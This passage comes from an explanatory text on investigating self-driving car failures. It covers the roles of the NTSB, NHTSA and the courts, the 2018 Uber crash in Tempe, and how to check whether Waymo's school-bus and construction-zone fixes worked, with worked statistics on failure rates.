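An analyst using CAST still has to decide where to stop, since every management decision has causes of its own. It is reasonable to stop when a further answer would no longer change what the manufacturer, the road authority or the regulator does. For the taped sign, that means finding out why nobody tested the network on damaged signs, but probably not tracing the history of the company's budget.

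## Writing the finding and checking that the fix works

After the tests, investigators have to write down what caused the failure. Those working for a manufacturer, a safety agency, a regulator or a court have to establish different things, so their answers about the same crash can differ without contradicting each other.

### What each investigator must establish

| Investigator | What it must establish | How independent it is | What it can see |
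|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's engineers | Which change would prevent a recurrence | Not independent, since they may be judging their own work | Everything the company recorded, including code, training data and test results |
| NTSB | The probable cause, and what would prevent similar crashes | A federal agency that does not regulate carmakers | The vehicle and the scene directly, but the software mostly through data from the company |
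| NHTSA | Whether the vehicles have a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk | Independent of manufacturers, though the NTSB may criticise its rules | Crash reports from the whole industry, and whatever it demands from the company |
| A court | Whether somebody is legally liable for the harm | The judge and jury are independent, but each side usually hires its own experts | The evidence that the two sides obtain and present |

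The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident but does not assign fault or blame, as it states in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. US law also bars the use of NTSB accident reports in civil suits for damages, so if the NTSB names a driver's distraction as the probable cause, anyone suing that driver still has to prove the case with other evidence.

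A recall doesn't prove that anyone found the root cause. NHTSA can treat a behaviour as a defect before knowing its cause. In Waymo's filings on school buses and freeway construction zones, the section headed "Description of the cause" is blank, although the school-bus filing explains the mechanism elsewhere.

Regulators often learn of a problem late. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025 because of media reports, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November. After 20 November, Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, was still asking the company whether it had a fix.

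### The parts of a sound finding

A sound finding sets out the causal chain one link at a time. For each link it gives the evidence, the alternatives that investigators rejected, their confidence, and a result that would change their minds. For the invented taped-sign case, it might look like this:

| Link | Evidence | Alternative considered | Confidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
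| The tape made the camera misread the sign | The new version misread the taped copy on 120 of 200 passes and the clean copy on 4 | Glare, but the engineers drove in random order and varied light | High | The car reads the original sign correctly with the tape still on it |
| The update made the misreading much more likely | The old version misread the taped copy on 8 of 200 passes | An equally weak old version | High | The log shows that the car was still running the old version that morning |
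| The camera's priority over the map let the error through | The map's value stayed at 30 | A wrong map | High | The car still accelerates in a replay that gives the map priority |
| A test with taped signs would have stopped the release | The test set had none, and ten would almost certainly have exposed the weakness | A release despite a failed test | Moderate | The manufacturer released other versions that failed similar tests |
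| Nobody designed the tape to fool this car | Random positions worked about as well | A position found by computer search | Low | A witness, or matching strips on nearby signs |

Each link needs its own confidence level because uncertainty accumulates across the chain. If a chain has four independent links, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all four are right is only about 66%.

The last column is the hardest to fill in. No test could disprove a finding such as "the training data was inadequate" until somebody specifies which images were missing and what adding them should change.

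The NTSB's Uber report follows several good practices. It keeps the facts in one chapter and the analysis in another, so a reader who rejects the analysis can still use the facts. It lists what the investigators ruled out, including the operator's experience, fatigue and the car's mechanical condition. It also states what they could not determine, such as how the pedestrian had reached the central reservation.

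### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing its own driving system on a modified Volvo SUV in Tempe. The car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

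| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
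| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it repeatedly discarded the sensors' record of the woman moving across the road. It also gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary.

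The software also assigned pedestrians a goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Correcting the crosswalk assumption alone would not have helped in this crash, because the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Keeping her earlier positions when her classification changed might have helped.

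By 1.2 seconds before the impact, avoiding the woman required harder braking than the system allowed. In such an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because it was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph.

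By a rough estimate from the NTSB's figures, a correct prediction would have prevented the crash if it had made the car start braking by about 2.2 seconds before the impact. The system limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop. The lidar had first detected her three seconds before the car had to start braking.

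The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

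The probable cause does not mention the software by name, but the organisational findings depend on how the software worked. A system that withholds braking for a second is much safer if somebody is watching the road, so supervising the operators was part of making the design safe. Uber could check on the operators afterwards but rarely did. It had also gone from two operators per car to one less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019).

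| Technical fact | Company practice behind it | What Uber changed |
|---|---|---|
| A new classification erased an object's history | Uber did not adequately manage the risk from the system's known limits | The system keeps the history, and Uber planned a formal safety management system |
| The system withheld braking and relied on the operator | Uber rarely checked whether operators were watching the road | A second operator and live monitoring of attention |
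| Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking were off | Uber switched them off without fully replacing them | Volvo's systems stay available during tests |

None of the NTSB's six recommendations was for a particular software change. The NTSB recommended that Uber complete its safety management system, and the other five recommendations concern how governments oversee testing. This makes sense because correcting one tracking rule would not have prevented a crash involving a different software fault and another distracted operator.

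The findings do not explain why the classification kept changing. The training data may have contained too few examples of people pushing bicycles, or the lidar may have captured too few points at that distance. Keeping an object's history makes these changes less dangerous in either case, so even if that fix works, it would not show what caused them.

Fortune reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, the car would have had ample time to stop. But the claim came from Uber itself and concerned the scene its engineers had studied most closely.

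### Using the fix to test the diagnosis

A diagnosis implies a prediction about what will happen when engineers remove the cause. They should write the prediction down before they release the fix, since almost any later improvement can look like success. A thorough check has five steps:

1. State which failures should become rarer, by how much, and which behaviour should stay the same.
2. Replay the original failure, then test new scenes of the same kind that the engineers did not use to design the fix.
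3. Look for side effects. A car that now waits properly for school buses might also wait for parked ones.
4. Install the fix on part of the fleet and compare those cars with the others in the same city and weeks.
5. After the full release, count failures per encounter and find the cause of each one.

A month without violations after a fix may be weak evidence that the fix works. Suppose cars illegally passed one in every 500 stopped school buses before the fix, then encounter 300 in the month after it. Even if the fix does nothing, there is a 55% chance that they pass none of them illegally. Showing at 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 5,000 would take about 15,000 encounters without a violation.

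How the cars perform while the company is restricting them is not evidence about the software. The same problem makes it hard to judge the interim remedy in Waymo's flooded-road recall. Tesla's estimate that an update may have affected three of the nine reduced-visibility crashes remains a prediction until somebody replays those crashes with the update.

Official follow-up doesn't necessarily show whether a fix works. In *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA reminds Waymo to submit eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. Such reports mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy. That is useful when owners have to take their cars to a garage, but Waymo can update its whole fleet in two weeks, which may be long before anyone knows whether the remedy works.

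### Why a failure may come back

If a failure recurs after a fix, the diagnosis may have been wrong, but there are three other common explanations.

| Explanation | What investigators would expect | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | The failure is about as common per encounter as before | Replay the old failures through the new software and see whether they persist |
| Incomplete fix | The old failures disappear, but the same mechanism appears in other conditions | Compare the faulty module and the scene in old and new cases |
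| More exposure | The count rises, but the rate per encounter stays the same or falls | Divide the failures by the number of relevant encounters |
| Different cause | The repaired part works, and something else fails | Trace each new failure separately, including any remote messages |

A fix can work even if violations rise afterwards, because the fleet may have more encounters and other faults may cause the same violation. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 12 school buses in 6,000 encounters before a fix and 15 in 30,000 encounters afterwards. The count has risen, but the rate has fallen from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000. From the logs, engineers trace all 12 earlier violations to the fault they repaired, but only three of the later ones. The fix has therefore cut that fault's rate by 95%, from 1 in 500 to 1 in 10,000.

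The other 12 later violations have different causes, but those causes may not be new. At the same rate, they would have produced an average of 2.4 violations in the first 6,000 encounters, with a 9% chance of none.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo concluded that the prediction change in its August 2025 release made cars drive on when they should have waited for a school bus. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. According to the recall filing at NHTSA, the update also contained "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, so a fall in violations would not show which change was responsible.

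There was already evidence in December that the diagnosis did not cover every violation. Waymo's filing of 10 December attributed 12 citations to the behaviour, all from before the fix was complete. But Austin's school district had counted 20 by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Even if all 12 were in Austin, eight of the district's 20 either had a different cause or Waymo had not yet linked them to the fault. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, and told CBS News that the company refused.

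Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this area, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo may be right, since human drivers often pass school buses illegally. The comparison is relevant to how dangerous the cars are, but it doesn't show whether the update removed the defect.

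The violation on 12 January 2026 shows that the same outcome can have a different cause. A remote worker wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Four human drivers then passed the bus before the worker, who was in Michigan, replied. The Waymo drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out, and a fifth human driver followed it.

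Engineers could test the worker's role by replaying the scene with the answer changed to "Yes". If the car then stayed where it was, the wrong answer was a necessary cause. They would also need to know what the worker could see on the screen, and whether the car had already detected the extended stop arms. If it had, they should ask why the remote worker's answer alone could override that detection.

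The NTSB describes this account as preliminary and has not determined a probable cause. Waymo and the school district are parties to its investigation.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix, formally a recall query, on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after the remedy date of 17 November 2025, and the agency also wants to identify what caused those later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

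That majority is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the fix failed. About 13 weeks of school passed between the start of the school year and the remedy date, and roughly 35 between the remedy date and the query. If the cars met the same number of buses each week, the violation rate could have fallen by about 60% and there would still have been as many incidents after the fix as before it.

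The Straits Times quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but citations don't capture every violation. Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case of the August fault, and that case did not lead to a citation. Violations per stopped bus would be a better measure.

On the public evidence, Waymo's diagnosis is more likely to be incomplete than wrong. The company identified a plausible mechanism for the autumn violations, but at least one later violation involved something else. To confirm this, NHTSA would need the software version, logs and any remote messages for each incident after the fix.

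### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's construction-zone problem had recurred once before the June 2026 recall. After its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April, the company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars detect closures better. In May, cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Measures aimed at closed ramps might not have prevented this, because the cars entered the construction zone in a different way.

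In its recall filing, Waymo blamed poor recognition of construction zones, misplaced priorities, or both. In the first version, dated 17 June, it promised software improvements to keep cars out of construction zones and detect when they were in one, along with additional operating procedures, according to NHTSA. According to the more detailed version of 2 July, the update improved recognition, gave construction zones more appropriate priority over other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and allow more remote assistance.

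Making all these changes at once was sensible for safety, but it meant that if the incidents stopped, nobody could tell whether recognition or priority had been the main problem. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, nine days after it started installing the update, and every driverless car had the software by 29 June, according to NHTSA.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The DMV called them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and it did not need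 to establish the root cause to impose the ban.

Waymo responded that the encounters on US 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, and stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets while it evaluated its performance. On 19 November it filed two more recalls. One covers cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, which Waymo says happens in unusual circumstances. The other concerns officers directing traffic by hand. It follows a collision in which something temporarily blocked a car's view of an officer whose directions it had followed. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reports that Waymo had completed the update for manual traffic control on 6 November but was still working on a remedy for closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the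 number of recalled vehicles as 4,488.

The closed-lane recall covers much the same behaviour as the one in June, so the June remedy was not enough. A Waymo spokesperson called the recalls "standard steps" in validating and refining the technology as the company expands, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Software recalls can be a sign that a company is dealing openly with problems.

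The problem may have recurred partly because Waymo's cars were passing more closures. The company expanded its service area in the Bay Area, Sacramento and San Diego in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per million miles was falling. Investigators would need the equivalent rate for construction zones, because the overall crash rate can fall while a problem with closed lanes persists.

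They also need to decide what to count as one failure. Engadget reports that the three cars near Burlingame entered on separate occasions, while The Straits Times describes a single incident on 5 November. If all three cars followed the same badly placed cones, that is evidence of one difficult layout, whereas failures at three different layouts would suggest a more general weakness.

The Highway Patrol incident probably has a different cause. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and this incident involved a moving roadblock on an open freeway.

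For the Burlingame closure, engineers could replay the May recordings through the software the cars ran in November. If the software still drove into the closed lanes, the June remedy had failed on the cases that prompted it. If it stayed out, the remedy was too narrow to cover Burlingame. Engineers could then check the 5 November logs to see whether the system failed to recognise the zone or recognised it and drove in anyway, which would suggest a problem with how it ranks priorities.

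The DMV says the ban will remain until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A convincing demonstration would use many closures that someone else had laid out and Waymo's engineers had not seen. If the cars entered none of 60 different closures, the true entry rate could still be as high as 1 in 20. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100 would take about 300 closures without an entry.

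Waymo plans to continue freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. The specialists may take over before a car enters a closed lane, so if the car stays out during a drive, that doesn't prove the software would have kept it out. For each takeover near a closure, engineers should simulate what the car would have done without the takeover, and count it as a failure if the simulated car enters the closed lane.
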